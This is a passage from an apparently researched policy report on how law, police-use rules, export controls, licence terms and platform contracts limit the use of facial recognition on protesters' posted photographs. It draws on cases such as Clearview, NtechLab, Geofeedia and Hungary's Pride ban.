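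Exemptions for security services leave another gap. The GDPR does not govern EU countries' national security work, and the AI Act exempts systems used only for national security. The Upper Tribunal's ruling, if upheld, would make a private supplier answerable for the gallery it builds, but it would not let the ICO regulate a foreign intelligence agency that searches the gallery or builds its own.

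Data-protection law protects dissidents least where the government pursuing them also writes the exceptions. Russian law requires written consent for biometric data, but the European Court of Human Rights lists exceptions to this rule under laws on defence, security, counterterrorism, transport security and operational-search activities, the police powers used against Glukhin. A Russian protester therefore cannot rely on the consent rule when police say they are acting under one of these laws.

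A foreign company's face database can still affect people in such countries. If Clearview or a competitor sold searches to a repressive government, an EU order to delete Europeans' faces would protect an exile in Berlin better than a dissident in Moscow. Even the exile would gain little if their home government already had their passport photograph.

### What the law can still change

Data-protection law is most likely to work when it makes a gallery hard to sell or use locally. The Swedish fine gave other European police forces a reason to stop their officers from using Clearview. The AI Act adds a much larger potential penalty for building a similar gallery for the European market. Both reduce the number of police officers who can search for a face, though neither removes it from Clearview's servers.

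The threat of lawsuits can also change what large companies keep. In November 2021, the year a court approved its $650 million settlement, Facebook said it would shut down its face recognition system and delete the face templates of more than a billion people. The company cited wider public concerns and uncertain regulation, so the Illinois law was probably only part of the reason. The deletion was still far larger than any that a regulator is known to have obtained from Clearview. Facebook did not delete the photographs, and other companies could still scrape any that users had left public.

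Court cases also force companies to reveal how their systems work. Much of what the public knows about Clearview's crawlers, including the profile names they save, comes from evidence its general counsel gave in the British case. Regulators elsewhere can use these details to write more precise orders, for example by requiring a company to delete photographs and also stop making embeddings.

For individuals, the most practical result so far is the right to opt out. Clearview has extended its opt-out programme from Illinois to other states with newer privacy laws, including California and Virginia. People there must know the company exists and ask to opt out, which few are likely to do. Clearview's crawlers may also find their pictures again, so the company needs some way of recognising their faces to keep them out of its results.

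## Can limits on police use and on exports work?

Limits on police searches can protect people in posted protest photographs better than data-protection law can, because they apply even to searches of records the police hold lawfully. But these limits depend on courts and regulators that can check what officers do, and most existing rules are stricter for live cameras than for stored pictures. Export controls have achieved less. The EU acted against NtechLab about four years after the company licensed its software in Iran, and the United States acted about a year later, but neither could take the software back.

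### Ways to restrict police searches

Suppose someone posts a video of a march and the police want to identify the people in it. The table shows how four kinds of rules would affect that search.

| Rule | Effect on the search | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Full ban | Police cannot run it | Also protects a marcher who stabbed someone |
| Exclusion for peaceful assemblies | Police can search only for people suspected of violence | The authorities may decide too readily that a march was not peaceful |
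| Serious-crime threshold | Police cannot search for someone who only failed to give notice | Legislators can increase the penalties for protest offences |
| Warrant | A judge must approve it first | The judge hears only from the police, who may leave out awkward facts |

American cities and states have tried several limits on police use of facial recognition. San Francisco banned its police from using it in 2019, but The Washington Post reported in 2024 that officers had since asked other agencies to run at least five searches for them, none of which produced a match. Police in Austin, Texas, which has a similar ban, made at least 13 such requests, some of which produced matches. A ban therefore also needs to cover searches that other agencies run for the police, although 18 known requests in several years is very few.

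Maine's 2021 law sets a serious-crime threshold and requires probable cause to believe that the unknown person in the picture committed the crime, so police cannot search for everyone else in the video. Washington State forbids agencies to use facial recognition on people because of their political views or their participation in a lawful event. This comes close to exempting peaceful assemblies, but an officer can still claim another reason for the search.

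The UN human rights office went further in a June 2020 report on assemblies and new technology. It recommended that states never use facial recognition to identify peaceful participants in an assembly. This recommendation makes no distinction between live cameras and later searches, so it covers posted videos too. The report also called for a moratorium on using the technology at peaceful assemblies until the authorities can show that it meets privacy standards, has no significant accuracy problems and does not discriminate. The recommendations are not binding.

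That recommendation is easier to follow with a posted video than with a live camera. A live system has to scan every passer-by to find one wanted person, whereas an officer with a video can pick out the man throwing a bottle and search only for him. But police can also run every face in the crowd against a database, and a warrant covering the whole video would do little to prevent that, so a useful rule has to specify which faces they may search for.

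### Live and retrospective searches under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act bans building facial recognition databases by untargeted scraping. It also treats live and retrospective searches very differently. Police may use live facial recognition in public places for only three purposes: finding missing people and victims of certain crimes such as trafficking, preventing an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and finding suspects in listed serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. A country must pass its own law before its police can use these exceptions. A court or an independent authority must approve each use in advance, although in an emergency the police can start first and request approval within 24 hours.

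The Act classes retrospective searches as high-risk but allows them. Police looking for a suspect must request approval beforehand or within 48 hours, even if the offence is not serious. They need no approval for the initial identification of a potential suspect, provided they rely on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to the offence. They must record each search, and nobody may make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on a person based on the match alone. The Act also bans police from running untargeted searches that have no link to a crime, a threat of one or a missing person.

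This gap matters because police almost always search posted images after the event. The Act's preamble says that retrospective searches can involve pictures from private devices, which would include a bystander's phone. When police try to identify someone in a protest video they found online, they are usually making an initial identification, which is the search with the fewest checks. A live stream could be an exception if police searched it during the march.

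There is a reasonable argument for treating live use more strictly than retrospective use. Live use affects everyone who walks past, and officers may stop somebody within seconds, before anyone can correct a mistake. A retrospective search leaves time for review, but it can cover years of old posts, and people cannot avoid it by taking another street. In its *Submission to Home Office consultation on a new legal framework*, the campaign group Statewatch considers retrospective use just as problematic as live use.

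The AI Act's high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027. The police directive's strict necessity test applies whether or not they are postponed. That older rule may protect someone who appears in a posted protest video more than the AI Act does.

### Hungary's law on banned events

In March 2025 the Hungarian parliament, then controlled by Viktor Orbán's party, banned assemblies that broke a 2021 "child protection" law restricting the portrayal of homosexuality to minors. The main target was Budapest Pride. Anyone who attended a banned event risked a fine of up to 200,000 forints (about €500). The same package let police use facial recognition for every petty offence. Previously they could use it only for petty offences punishable by detention. Police send a picture to the state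 forensic institute, which compares it with a government gallery of identity photographs. That picture could in principle come from a social media page as well as from a police camera.

Digital rights groups, including European Digital Rights and the Civil Liberties Union for Europe, argued that this broke the AI Act's ban on live identification because the institute could return a name quickly enough for the search to count as live. If so, the law was clearly illegal, because attending a banned march is not one of the serious crimes the Act lists. The obvious reply is that comparing still pictures after an event is a retrospective search rather than a live one.

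If that reply is right, the AI Act offered the marchers very little. Its high-risk rules did not yet apply. Even when they do, police will need only a link to a criminal offence, and Hungary had made attendance an offence. Lawyers could dispute whether a petty offence counts as a criminal one, but a government can remove that doubt by increasing the penalty. The test of strict necessity and the European Court of Human Rights' ruling in favour of Glukhin, both from outside the Act, provided stronger objections. Glukhin had also protested peacefully and committed only a minor offence.

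The march went ahead on 28 June 2025 as a city council event. Organisers estimated a record turnout of up to 200,000, so the threat of identification did not keep the crowd small, although anger at the ban probably brought many people out. In July the police said they would not act against participants, so no court had to decide whether face searches of the marchers would have been legal.

Prosecutors did charge organisers, including the mayor, Gergely Karácsony. They dropped the charges after the EU's highest court found that the legal basis for the bans violated EU law (Worthy News, 2026, *Hungary Drops Pride-Related Charges After EU Court Ruling*). By then Hungary had a new government under Péter Magyar, who took office in May 2026. On 13 October, parliament voted to remove the anti-LGBTQ provisions from the 2021 law (Lavers, 2026, *Hungarian lawmakers approve bill to remove anti-LGBTQ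 provisions from ‘child protection’ law*).

The vote removes the grounds for banning Pride, but a separate rule extends facial recognition to petty offences, and it is unclear whether parliament will narrow it. If the rule stays, a later government could use it against people at other banned protests. An election and a ruling on discrimination helped Hungary's marchers, while the AI Act's limits on facial recognition remained untested.

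### Britain's planned law

British police use facial recognition under a patchwork of general laws. The Home Office consulted on a law specific to the technology between December 2025 and February 2026 and received 1,261 responses online and 588 by email, according to EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026).

Campaigners and academics disagreed about how strict the law should be. Statewatch wanted a ban because it believed live use could not be regulated effectively. The civil liberties group Liberty, in *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), preferred the EU's approach to live cameras, with a ban by default and independent approval for serious cases. Oswald, McCartney and colleagues, in *Government consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement* (2026), proposed sorting uses by risk and requiring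 independent approval beforehand only for high-risk ones. This could cover posted images better than a distinction between live and later searches, provided high-risk uses included identifying protesters.

A proposed amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill would have made police pause live facial recognition at protests until Parliament approved a code of practice, according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026). One speaker pointed out that the same bill would criminalise some people who tried to stay anonymous at protests. The legal reform group JUSTICE (2026) wanted the government to drop that offence. Limits on facial recognition at protests become more important if people there may not cover their faces.

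The UK government announced its decision on 4 November 2026. In *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), the Home Office promises a statutory code, independent tests for bias and a new watchdog that could ask a court to stop a force from using the technology. A specific law would require police use to be "intelligence led and proportionate". The policing minister, Sarah Jones, gave an unpaid parking fine as an example of something too minor to justify its use, according to TechRadar's *UK policing minister promises new facial recognition camera laws*.

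According to the announcement, the new requirement means that officers would use facial recognition only when they believe wanted people could be in an area. That makes sense for a camera van, but it gives no guidance on a video posted last week. The announcement also contains no separate rule for protests. William Webster, who oversees police biometrics, welcomed the plan in the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner's *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026). But he asked what the tests of necessity and proportionality would look like, which safeguards would be in the law itself rather than the code, and whether the watchdog would have enough money.

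Police are expanding their use of facial recognition in the meantime. On 20 November London's Metropolitan Police said 100 officers were trying out handheld facial recognition, according to Big Brother Watch (2026), a privacy group that criticised the trial. Liberty says retrospective searches of the national police database have almost doubled since 2023, and forces will be able to adopt a new algorithm for such searches in 2027. The bill meant to contain the new rules had not reached Parliament by mid-November.

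### The case for regulated use

People who prefer regulation to a ban point first to arrests. In *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025), the Home Office credits live facial recognition with 962 arrests in London, and retrospective searches with 127 arrests after the riots of summer 2024. The riot figure is more relevant here because, as in the Capitol investigation, police may depend on clips that people in the crowd posted. A full ban would make police rely on somebody recognising the attacker.

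The evidence that the technology prevents crime is weaker. Fixed live cameras in Croydon, south London, led to 173 arrests between October 2025 and March 2026, and the police reported 10.5 percent less crime there than a year earlier. Without a comparison with similar areas, nobody can tell how much of that drop the cameras caused. At the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, police used facial recognition to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven. The other 79 stops may have deterred some crime, but police stopped about 12 people for each arrest.

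Supporters also argue that rules can be updated. Gikay (2026), in *Response to the UK Government’s Consultation on New Legal Framework*, recommends putting the main safeguards in an act of Parliament and the detailed rules for particular uses in secondary legislation, which ministers can change more quickly. Ministers can also use that speed to weaken protections, so the rule on peaceful protesters belongs in the act.

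Regulation could also reduce hidden searches. Officers who have an approved system with a compulsory log have less reason to ask a neighbouring force to run a search or to try a public face-search site. Opponents reply that a legal system makes searches routine, and that every safeguard depends on the government in power. Hungary's example supports their concern, because its parliament extended an existing police system to marchers in a single vote. But a parliament can repeal a ban just as quickly. A ban would still delay searches, because after a repeal police would have to buy the software and build the gallery.

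The best rule for images posted on social media would probably let police search for one selected face when they have evidence that the person committed a serious crime. Each search would need independent approval and a record that the defence can see. The rule would forbid police to identify peaceful protesters. Police would lose few useful searches, since the case for facial recognition rests almost entirely on identifying violent offenders, missing people and victims.

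### What export controls and sanctions restrict

A country whose police don't answer to any court will not adopt such a rule, so other governments have tried to limit what its police can buy. These governments use three main tools, each restricting something different.

| Tool | What it restricts | Effect on NtechLab |
|---|---|---|
| EU dual-use controls | Exports from the EU of products with both civilian and military or security uses | None on its own sales, which it makes from Russia |
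| US Entity List | Supplies of American goods, software and technology to a listed company | Suppliers need a licence, which the US government will normally refuse |
| EU human-rights sanctions | Money and other resources for a listed person or company, whose assets in the EU are frozen | Europeans cannot pay it or supply it |

None of these tools bars NtechLab from selling face-search software to Iran. The Entity List and the sanctions make it harder for the company to get money, chips and software, and the threat of losing access to these may discourage other vendors from similar sales.

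The EU's 2021 dual-use regulation requires sellers inside the EU to get permission to export surveillance products that are not on its control list if the authorities tell them that the buyer may use the products for internal repression or serious human rights violations. Sellers who discover such a risk themselves must report it. However, the rule covers only products "specially designed" for covert surveillance through information and telecommunication systems. Facial recognition also unlocks phones and opens airport gates, so an exporter can argue that it does not qualify. Under Commission guidelines from 2024, software for analysing stored video, the kind that would be relevant to posted images, could qualify depending on its design.

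The United States puts foreign companies on its Entity List when it has reasonable cause to believe that they act against its security or foreign policy interests. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions to the Entity List* (2024), a committee of several departments can add a company by majority vote but can remove one only by unanimous vote. The stricter rule for removal makes a listing a more serious threat to a company that needs American parts.

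### How the controls worked on NtechLab

NtechLab authorised its Iranian partner to use FindFace in August 2019. The EU sanctioned NtechLab, fellow Russian developer Tevian and Moscow officials on 20 July 2023. The EU's governments said those responsible had "misused facial recognition technology to carry out mass arbitrary arrests" in Russia, as quoted in Agence Europe's *EU sanctions 18 individuals and five entities responsible for human rights violations*. The United States added both developers to the Entity List on 11 December 2024 because the Russian government used their software to track and target peaceful protesters.

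Both decisions were about Russia. Outsiders did not learn of the Iranian contracts until March 2026, so nobody could have sanctioned the company for them earlier. An Iranian with inside knowledge of the industry told Abdelilah and Métézeau that the state's buyers avoid public tenders and leave no records. Later sanctions could not switch off the software, because Iranian customers had licences that did not expire and could search stored pictures without a continuing service from Moscow.

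It is unclear from NtechLab's own figures whether the sanctions hurt its sales. Business Insider reported in July 2022 that the company had more than 1,100 clients in over 60 countries, while it now claims 400 "major customers" in 34. It may have lost customers, or the newer figure may leave out small ones. The list of countries on its website is also incomplete, since Iran is missing. Selling in 34 countries would still mean that most of its foreign business does not depend on the EU or the United States.

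### Chinese vendors and other replacements

Chinese companies offer an alternative to Russian and Western suppliers. The United States put several of them, including Hikvision, SenseTime and Megvii, on the Entity List in October 2019 over repression in Xinjiang. In December 2024 it added Uniview, another Chinese company, which it accused of enabling surveillance of Uyghurs and other minorities.

*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), by Beraja, Kao and two co-authors, counted 201 facial recognition export deals by Chinese companies and 128 by American ones. Autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to buy from China, especially in years of domestic unrest, and the paper found no similar pattern for American exports. This suggests that some governments buy the software to deal with protests. It does not show that they would have gone without it if China had refused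 to sell, and the count leaves out secret deals like Iran's.

A government can also build its own system. Researchers have published training methods such as ArcFace, and anyone can download working models. The Iranian insider considered FindFace better than anything made in Iran, and said local products might work, but not on live video of moving faces. Searching posted photographs is easier, because the search need not run in real time and an officer can choose the clearest image. Governments can therefore probably replace barred products most easily when the task is identifying people from their posts.

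Higher prices alone are unlikely to stop a government, since a state could afford even ten times the price of Iran's licences. Export controls could do more by cutting off updates and technical help. Face search has improved quickly in recent years, and a buyer stuck with an old version misses those improvements. But this works only if the vendor stops supporting the customer, and Western sanctions do not force a Russian company to do so.

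Controls may also limit access to training data. In 2018 the Chinese company CloudWalk agreed to build a facial recognition system for Zimbabwe, reportedly in return for access to pictures that would help its software recognise African faces. If fewer countries accept such deals, the vendor has fewer faces to train its software on. Data that is already public is much harder to withhold. In 2019 Microsoft withdrew a collection of about 10 million photographs of 100,000 people after Chinese surveillance companies had used it, but copies continued to circulate.

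## Can content licences and website terms keep photographs out of face databases?

Conditions attached to a photograph can give the photographer a claim against a company that copies it into a face database. They are much weaker against a company abroad, and almost useless against police. Platforms have more power than photographers because they can cut off customers they supply with posts. In 2016, Instagram, Facebook and Twitter cut off Geofeedia, a company that helped American police monitor protests.

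Under the proposal, people who post photographs would attach a condition such as "no biometric or surveillance use" and enforce it through copyright or contract. Anyone who copies a photograph needs the copyright owner's permission or a legal exception, even if they never agreed to the condition. A contract binds only those who agreed to it, so a notice on a profile page does little against a crawler whose operator never accepted the terms.

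### Who holds what

Suppose a bystander photographs a marcher and posts the picture on Instagram.

| Who | What they hold | What they could use against a face-search company |
|---|---|---|
| The bystander | Copyright in the photograph | A claim that the company copied it without permission |
| The marcher | No copyright, but privacy and data-protection rights in some countries | Those rights, but not a licence condition |
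| Instagram | A broad, non-exclusive licence to use the picture, and its own terms for users | Its terms, and its control over access |

A protester photographed by someone else has the most to lose but cannot attach licence conditions to the photograph. Danish law is typical. The photographer has the exclusive right to copy and publish a photograph, according to the explanatory notes to a Danish *Draft act amending the Copyright Act*. People who commission a portrait can stop the photographer from publishing it, but a protester photographed by a stranger has not commissioned the picture. Licence conditions therefore suit selfies, where the subject is also the photographer, much better than protest photographs.

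Copyright does not protect facts, including the shape of a person's face. Software has to copy a photograph before it can measure the face, so a copyright claim has to be about that copy. A company that deleted the photograph and kept only the embedding would be harder to sue for what it did afterwards. Clearview AI keeps its photographs because its customers want to see them.

In the United States, fair use allows some copying without permission. Courts consider the purpose of the copying, the kind of work, how much was copied and the effect on the work's market. In *Perfect 10 v. Amazon* (2007), a federal appeals court held that Google's thumbnail copies of a publisher's photographs were probably fair use because they directed people to web pages, which was a different purpose from that of the originals. A face-search company could argue that its copies also serve a different purpose, and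 that they don't harm the market for people's holiday pictures because nobody was going to buy them. A photographer could reply that selling police the identity of the person in a picture is different from helping people find a web page.

If fair use failed, the damages could be large. American owners who registered a photograph before someone copied it can normally claim at least $750 without proving a loss. If one in 100,000 of Clearview's 70 billion images were a different registered photograph, the minimum would be

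700,000 × $750 = $525 million

which is more than twice what the company was worth in January 2024. Few people register their snapshots, though, and without registration the owner has to prove a loss or show that the company profited from that picture.

### IBM's million Flickr photographs

In January 2019 IBM released Diversity in Faces, a dataset meant to make facial recognition fairer. IBM took the pictures from YFCC-100M, according to Raicu's *Diverse Faces, Diverse Lenses*. That collection contains material from the photo-sharing site Flickr under licences from Creative Commons, a non-profit that writes standard licences for sharing work. IBM's paper, *Diversity in Faces* (2019), reports 0.97 million images. The faces are labelled under ten coding schemes, which cover, for example, the distances between facial features, pose, age and gender. Software did most of the labelling, according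 to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022).

The dataset was for training and testing software. Police could not have used it as a gallery because it did not include people's identities. MegaFace, another collection of Flickr pictures, was better suited to training software to recognise individuals because its training set sorted 4.7 million faces into 672,000 identities, according to *Algorithmic Discrimination* (2019). A person's picture in such a set helps improve a tool that may later identify other people.

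Every Creative Commons licence lets anyone copy and share a picture if they credit the photographer. Some versions forbid commercial use or altered copies, but none has a term about facial recognition. The non-commercial condition might restrict a company that sells face searches but not a police force that builds its own system. The current licences also do not cover privacy or publicity rights, so a photographer's permission does not replace the consent of the people pictured.

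*FairFace* (2019), a later dataset, drew on the same Flickr collection but used only pictures whose licences allowed commercial use and adaptation. This respected the photographers' choices, but the people in the pictures still had no say.

NBC News reported on IBM's dataset in March 2019. Jessamyn West, a librarian in Vermont, learned that it included her picture of a couple eating ice cream with their two toddlers. She was surprised and angry, although she had given the picture a Creative Commons licence, according to a CNN report carried by CBS News. Another photographer, who had more than 700 pictures in the set, told NBC that the technology could restrict fundamental rights and that he could never accept its widespread use, as quoted in the blog post *Reply from IBM about my online photos scraped without consent*. The blogger believed that IBM had broken the non-commercial licence on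 his own pictures, but the other photographer objected mainly to surveillance, which no Creative Commons licence forbids.

IBM said only verified researchers had access and individuals could opt out, according to Fortune's *Millions of Flickr Photos Were Scraped to Train Facial Recognition Software* (2019). But it published no list of the pictures, so people could not easily find out whether they were included. NBC built a search tool for Flickr users and reported that getting a photograph removed was almost impossible, according to Biometric Update's *Report questions ethics of image collection for AI facial biometric training datasets*.

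Creative Commons replied to NBC's report the next day in *Use and Fair Use*, writing that copyright "is not a good tool to protect individual privacy" or to regulate surveillance, and that these questions belong in public policy. It added that fair use may allow copying regardless of the licence. The Center for Data Innovation's *Copyright Law Should Not Restrict AI Systems From Using Public Data* (2019) agreed, and argued that IBM had done nothing wrong. In *Creative Commons Biometrics*, Adam Harvey, an artist who documents face datasets, describes a more serious failure, a rift between what the licences were designed for and how common they are in training datasets, many of which have direct uses in commercial mass surveillance.

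Creative Commons is right that a licence can only give permission, so a photographer cannot use one to prevent copying that fair use already allows. Its licences are also irrevocable, so a photographer who changes the terms cannot withdraw permission from someone who copied the picture under the old ones. This is little help to people who chose an open licence before they had any reason to think about face search.

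People who sued over the dataset in 2020 relied on the Illinois biometric privacy law rather than copyright. A judge let most of a case against IBM proceed. Microsoft and Amazon, which had obtained copies, won their cases in 2022 because too little of what they did with the dataset had taken place in Illinois. IBM stopped selling general-purpose facial recognition in June 2020 and said it opposed the technology's use for mass surveillance and racial profiling.

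### Instructions for crawlers

Since 2025, several groups have worked on conditions that a crawler can read automatically. Their work builds on robots.txt, a file in which website owners list the pages that crawlers should avoid. Compliance is voluntary, and under the technical standard for robots.txt, its rules are "not a form of access authorization".

CC signals, which Creative Commons proposed in June 2025, let the owner of a collection ask for something in return when AI developers use it, such as credit or a contribution to the project. Really Simple Licensing, whose first full specification came out in December 2025, lets a website set terms and prices for uses such as search and AI training. Its early supporters included Reddit and Yahoo. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has been drafting a shared vocabulary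 for expressing similar preferences.

None of these schemes had a category for face recognition in its 2025 version. Refusing AI training would not clearly cover it, because a company can add a photograph to a gallery using a network that is already trained. Face search is arguably closer to ordinary search, which most websites want to allow. A new category would be easy to add, but robots.txt applies to a whole website, so Instagram would set the preference for all its users. Honest crawlers would obey it, but the operator of a secret crawler could ignore it.

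The EU's 2019 copyright directive lets anyone copy works for automated analysis if they have lawful access to them, unless the owner has reserved that right, for instance in machine-readable form. Computing an embedding from a photograph probably counts as such analysis, so a company that ignored a valid reservation could infringe copyright.

However, owners cannot opt out of a separate exception for scientific research. In 2024 a Hamburg court applied it to LAION, a non-profit that had downloaded a photographer's picture while building a dataset of image links for AI training. LAION won even though the picture agency's website terms forbade automated downloading.

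The AI Act adds a duty to identify and respect owners' opt-outs, as the European Audiovisual Observatory notes. But that duty applies to providers of general-purpose AI models, and face-search software is not normally such a model. The Act already bans building face databases by untargeted scraping, whether or not anyone has opted out. An opt-out is therefore most useful against commercial training sets, which the ban generally does not cover if nobody uses them to identify people.

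### Denmark's proposed right over one's likeness

People hold no copyright in pictures of themselves, and Denmark had not changed this when *Protecting Persona Biometric Data* (Hogenhout and Wangmo, 2025) was published. Denmark had only a draft law about deepfakes, which are realistic digital imitations of a person. The paper wrongly describes it as a law that gives people copyright over their own face or facial data, and wrongly says that Denmark had already adopted it.

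The draft that Denmark sent to the European Commission forbids making "realistic digitally generated imitations" of people's physical characteristics available to the public without their consent. The protection would last until 50 years after the person's death and also cover foreigners. The draft does not mention facial recognition and would rarely apply to it, because a face search returns real photographs, an embedding does not look like anybody, and a database that only police can open is not available to the public.

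Someone took a picture from culture minister Zenia Stampe's profile and turned it into a video in which she appeared to speak, according to B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026). The draft would give her grounds to have such a video removed, unless it counted as satire, but it would not stop anyone from copying the same picture into a face database.

The draft was due to take effect on 1 July 2026. Stampe instead introduced a bill on 8 October and said she hoped it would come into force around the turn of the year. The bill would still allow satire, parody and political criticism unless they amount to seriously dangerous misinformation, according to Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people's faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026). Stampe said one of its main aims is to make technology companies remove manipulated content quickly, in a statement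 quoted in The News International's *Denmark moves to ban AI deepfakes shared without consent* (2026). The earlier draft relied on the EU's Digital Services Act for such removals, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). The Act has procedures for reporting illegal content to platforms.

A future law could extend the right to face search, but copyright may be the wrong model. Verfassungsblog's *Copyrighting Voice and Image* (2026) points out that treating voice and image as intellectual property could make them transferable. A platform might then ask for rights over a user's face in the terms that users accept without reading. Hogenhout and Wangmo's solution avoids this by making rights over faces inalienable, so that nobody could sign them away. The copyright scholar Bernt Hugenholtz has also called copyright the wrong framework for deepfakes, and a parliamentary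 question in Folketinget's *Kulturudvalget (KUU) Alm. del* (2025) asked the minister to respond. According to the question, copyright traditionally helps people share creative work through licences and payment, whereas this law is meant to prevent sharing.

### What platforms can enforce through their terms

Platforms are better placed than most photographers to sue a scraper because they have lawyers, traffic records and a contract with every account holder. In early 2020 Twitter, Google, Facebook, LinkedIn and the payment service Venmo demanded that Clearview stop copying pictures from their sites. Clearview's chief executive replied that the company had a First Amendment right to public information. None of the five appears to have sued, and Clearview now claims to have more than 20 times as many images as it did then.

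American court rulings help explain why a lawsuit would have been risky. The data company hiQ collected information from public LinkedIn profiles, and LinkedIn tried to stop it. In 2022 a federal appeals court held that copying pages open to everyone probably does not break the main US law against computer hacking. But later that year a lower court found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, which hiQ had accepted. The case ended with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ and an order to stop scraping.

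Meta's case against Bright Data, an Israeli company that sells scraped data, also depended on whether the company had agreed to the terms. In January 2024 a judge found that Facebook's and Instagram's terms did not forbid Bright Data from collecting public pages while logged out, because it was not acting as a user when it did so. That May another judge dismissed a similar case brought by X. He reasoned that X held only a non-exclusive licence to its users' posts and could not use its terms to create a private copyright system for them.

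These rulings help Clearview, which copies only public pages. Platforms have a better case against companies that open accounts, because they have to accept the terms to do so. In January 2023 Meta sued Voyager Labs, which sells monitoring software to police and other customers, alleging that it had used more than 38,000 fake accounts to collect posts, photographs and friend lists from over 600,000 Facebook users. Facebook's terms forbid both fake accounts and scraping.

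A platform can strengthen its legal position against scrapers by showing less to people who are not logged in. A scraper must then either leave the pictures alone or accept a contract that forbids copying them. This also makes public posts harder for ordinary readers to see, which is a disadvantage for activists who want an audience.

### How Geofeedia lost its data

Geofeedia got posts through official data feeds, which platforms provide to approved companies under contract, so it did not need to scrape them. It let police search the posts by location. In October 2016, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Northern California published public records about this arrangement. Geofeedia had told police that it covered protests, and claimed more than 500 law enforcement and public safety clients.

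A Geofeedia marketing document described the 2015 protests in Baltimore after Freddie Gray, a young Black man, died from injuries he suffered in police custody. According to the document, police ran photographs from social media through facial recognition to find people with outstanding warrants, and arrested them directly from the crowd. If this is accurate, the probe images came from public posts, and platforms could interfere with that supply through the contracts Geofeedia depended on.

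After the ACLU told the platforms what it had found, Instagram and Facebook cut off Geofeedia's access in September 2016. Twitter did the same on the day the records became public. None of them had to win a lawsuit to do this. Geofeedia laid off about half of its staff the next month. In March 2017, Facebook and Instagram explicitly told developers that they could not use the feeds to build surveillance tools.

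This approach worked because Geofeedia needed a continuous supply of new posts, which the platforms could cut off. But the platforms acted only after outsiders had exposed the arrangement, and they decide how strictly to interpret their own rules. In 2020 The Intercept reported that Dataminr, a company with privileged access to Twitter's data, had helped police follow the protests over George Floyd's murder. Both companies denied that Dataminr's alerts amounted to surveillance. No platform can cut off access on decentralised networks that publish posts as an open feed.

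### Three collectors

Suppose a photographer posts a picture of a march with a clear ban on face recognition, and three collectors copy it.

The condition is most likely to work against a company in the photographer's own country, where the photographer can sue and a court can order the company to pay or to delete the picture. An American company would rely on fair use. A European one could not rely on the general exception for automated analysis if the photographer had properly reserved the right. But removing one picture from a gallery does not remove the marcher's face from other people's pictures.

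Copyright and contract terms are harder to enforce against a foreign company. Copyright treaties give the photographer rights in most countries, but the exceptions depend on local law. Japan and Singapore allow copying for data analysis, even by businesses, and in Singapore a contract cannot override that exception. If the photographer sues at home and wins, the company may have no assets there to seize. Clearview's European privacy fines remain unpaid for the same reason.

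Licence terms are largely unenforceable against security services. EU law lets member states allow copying for public security and for court proceedings. Russia's Civil Code permits it in criminal investigations and in cases over administrative offences, the kind of offence Nikolay Glukhin was charged with. A ban on police use by whoever took the Telegram pictures of him would therefore have had no legal effect. In the United States, a copyright owner can claim compensation from the federal government for infringement but cannot get a court order to stop it, and the same rule protects contractors who copy with the government's authorisation. The Supreme Court held in *Allen v. Cooper* (2020) that Congress had not validly removed the states' immunity from copyright suits. Foreign governments generally have immunity too, at least for police and intelligence work. To bring any claim, a photographer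 would also have to find out about the copying.

Attaching a condition takes almost no effort, and it may still help in a few cases. People who compile datasets carefully can filter out pictures with the wrong licence, as FairFace did with pictures whose licences didn't allow commercial use. A written objection from the person pictured could also support a data-protection complaint, because a company would find it harder to claim that this person expected to be in a face database. For protest photographs, the most useful agreement is probably between organisers and the photographers they invite, since it can settle which faces appear in the published pictures.

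## Are posts safer on decentralised services?

Public photographs are as easy to copy from decentralised services as from central platforms, and easier to copy from some. Decentralisation gives more protection to private account information, such as email addresses, because no single company holds everyone's. But police can seize a small operator's records, and most people on Bluesky, a Twitter-like service with more than 41 million users, still rely on one company.

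A decentralised service runs on many independently operated servers that exchange posts through a protocol, a shared set of technical rules. Mastodon uses ActivityPub and Bluesky uses the AT Protocol. Nostr is itself a protocol, and many apps use it.

### Where a post goes

Suppose a woman publicly posts a photograph of a march on all three.

Each Mastodon account is on one server, which may be run by a company, a club or a volunteer. When a user posts, her server stores the post and sends it to the inbox of each user it is addressed to on other servers, as O'Reilly's *Chapter 4. The ActivityPub Protocol* explains. Those servers keep copies, and the post spreads to more servers if a follower shares it. Mastodon and the services that exchange posts with it had over 15 million users on 22,000 servers by February 2025, according to *Understanding Decentralized Social Feed Curation on Mastodon*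 (2025).

Anyone can open a public Mastodon post at its web address without logging in. According to Mastodon's documentation, the software shrinks large pictures to 8.3 megapixels, or about 3,840 by 2,160 pixels. In a picture that wide, a face taking up one-fortieth of the width is still 96 pixels across, close to the 112 pixels that ArcFace uses.

Bluesky divides the work among several kinds of server, which Kleppmann, Frazee and colleagues (2024), most of them employees of the company, describe in *Bluesky and the AT Protocol*:

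1. The woman's personal data server stores her post and picture, and lets anyone download them.
2. A relay copies the posts from every data server it knows about and combines them into one public stream, known as the firehose.
3. The App View, a service that arranges posts for readers, takes her post from the firehose and fetches the picture. It then passes the picture to a content delivery network, a group of servers that supply copies to readers.
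4. Anyone else who subscribes to the firehose can also keep the post. The stream contains only a reference to the picture, so they have to fetch the picture separately.

Nostr has no home servers. The woman's app signs the post with a secret cryptographic key, which serves as her identity, and sends the post to several relays, simple message servers that anyone can run. Relays do not pass posts to each other. The picture usually stays on an ordinary web host, and the post links to it. Other people's apps fetch the post from a relay, and some services index the whole network.

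Police need only one of these copies to get a probe image. An officer can open the post like any other reader, as the Moscow police did with the Telegram pictures of Glukhin. Spreading the copies over more servers therefore does not protect the marchers in the photograph.

### The danger of a central database

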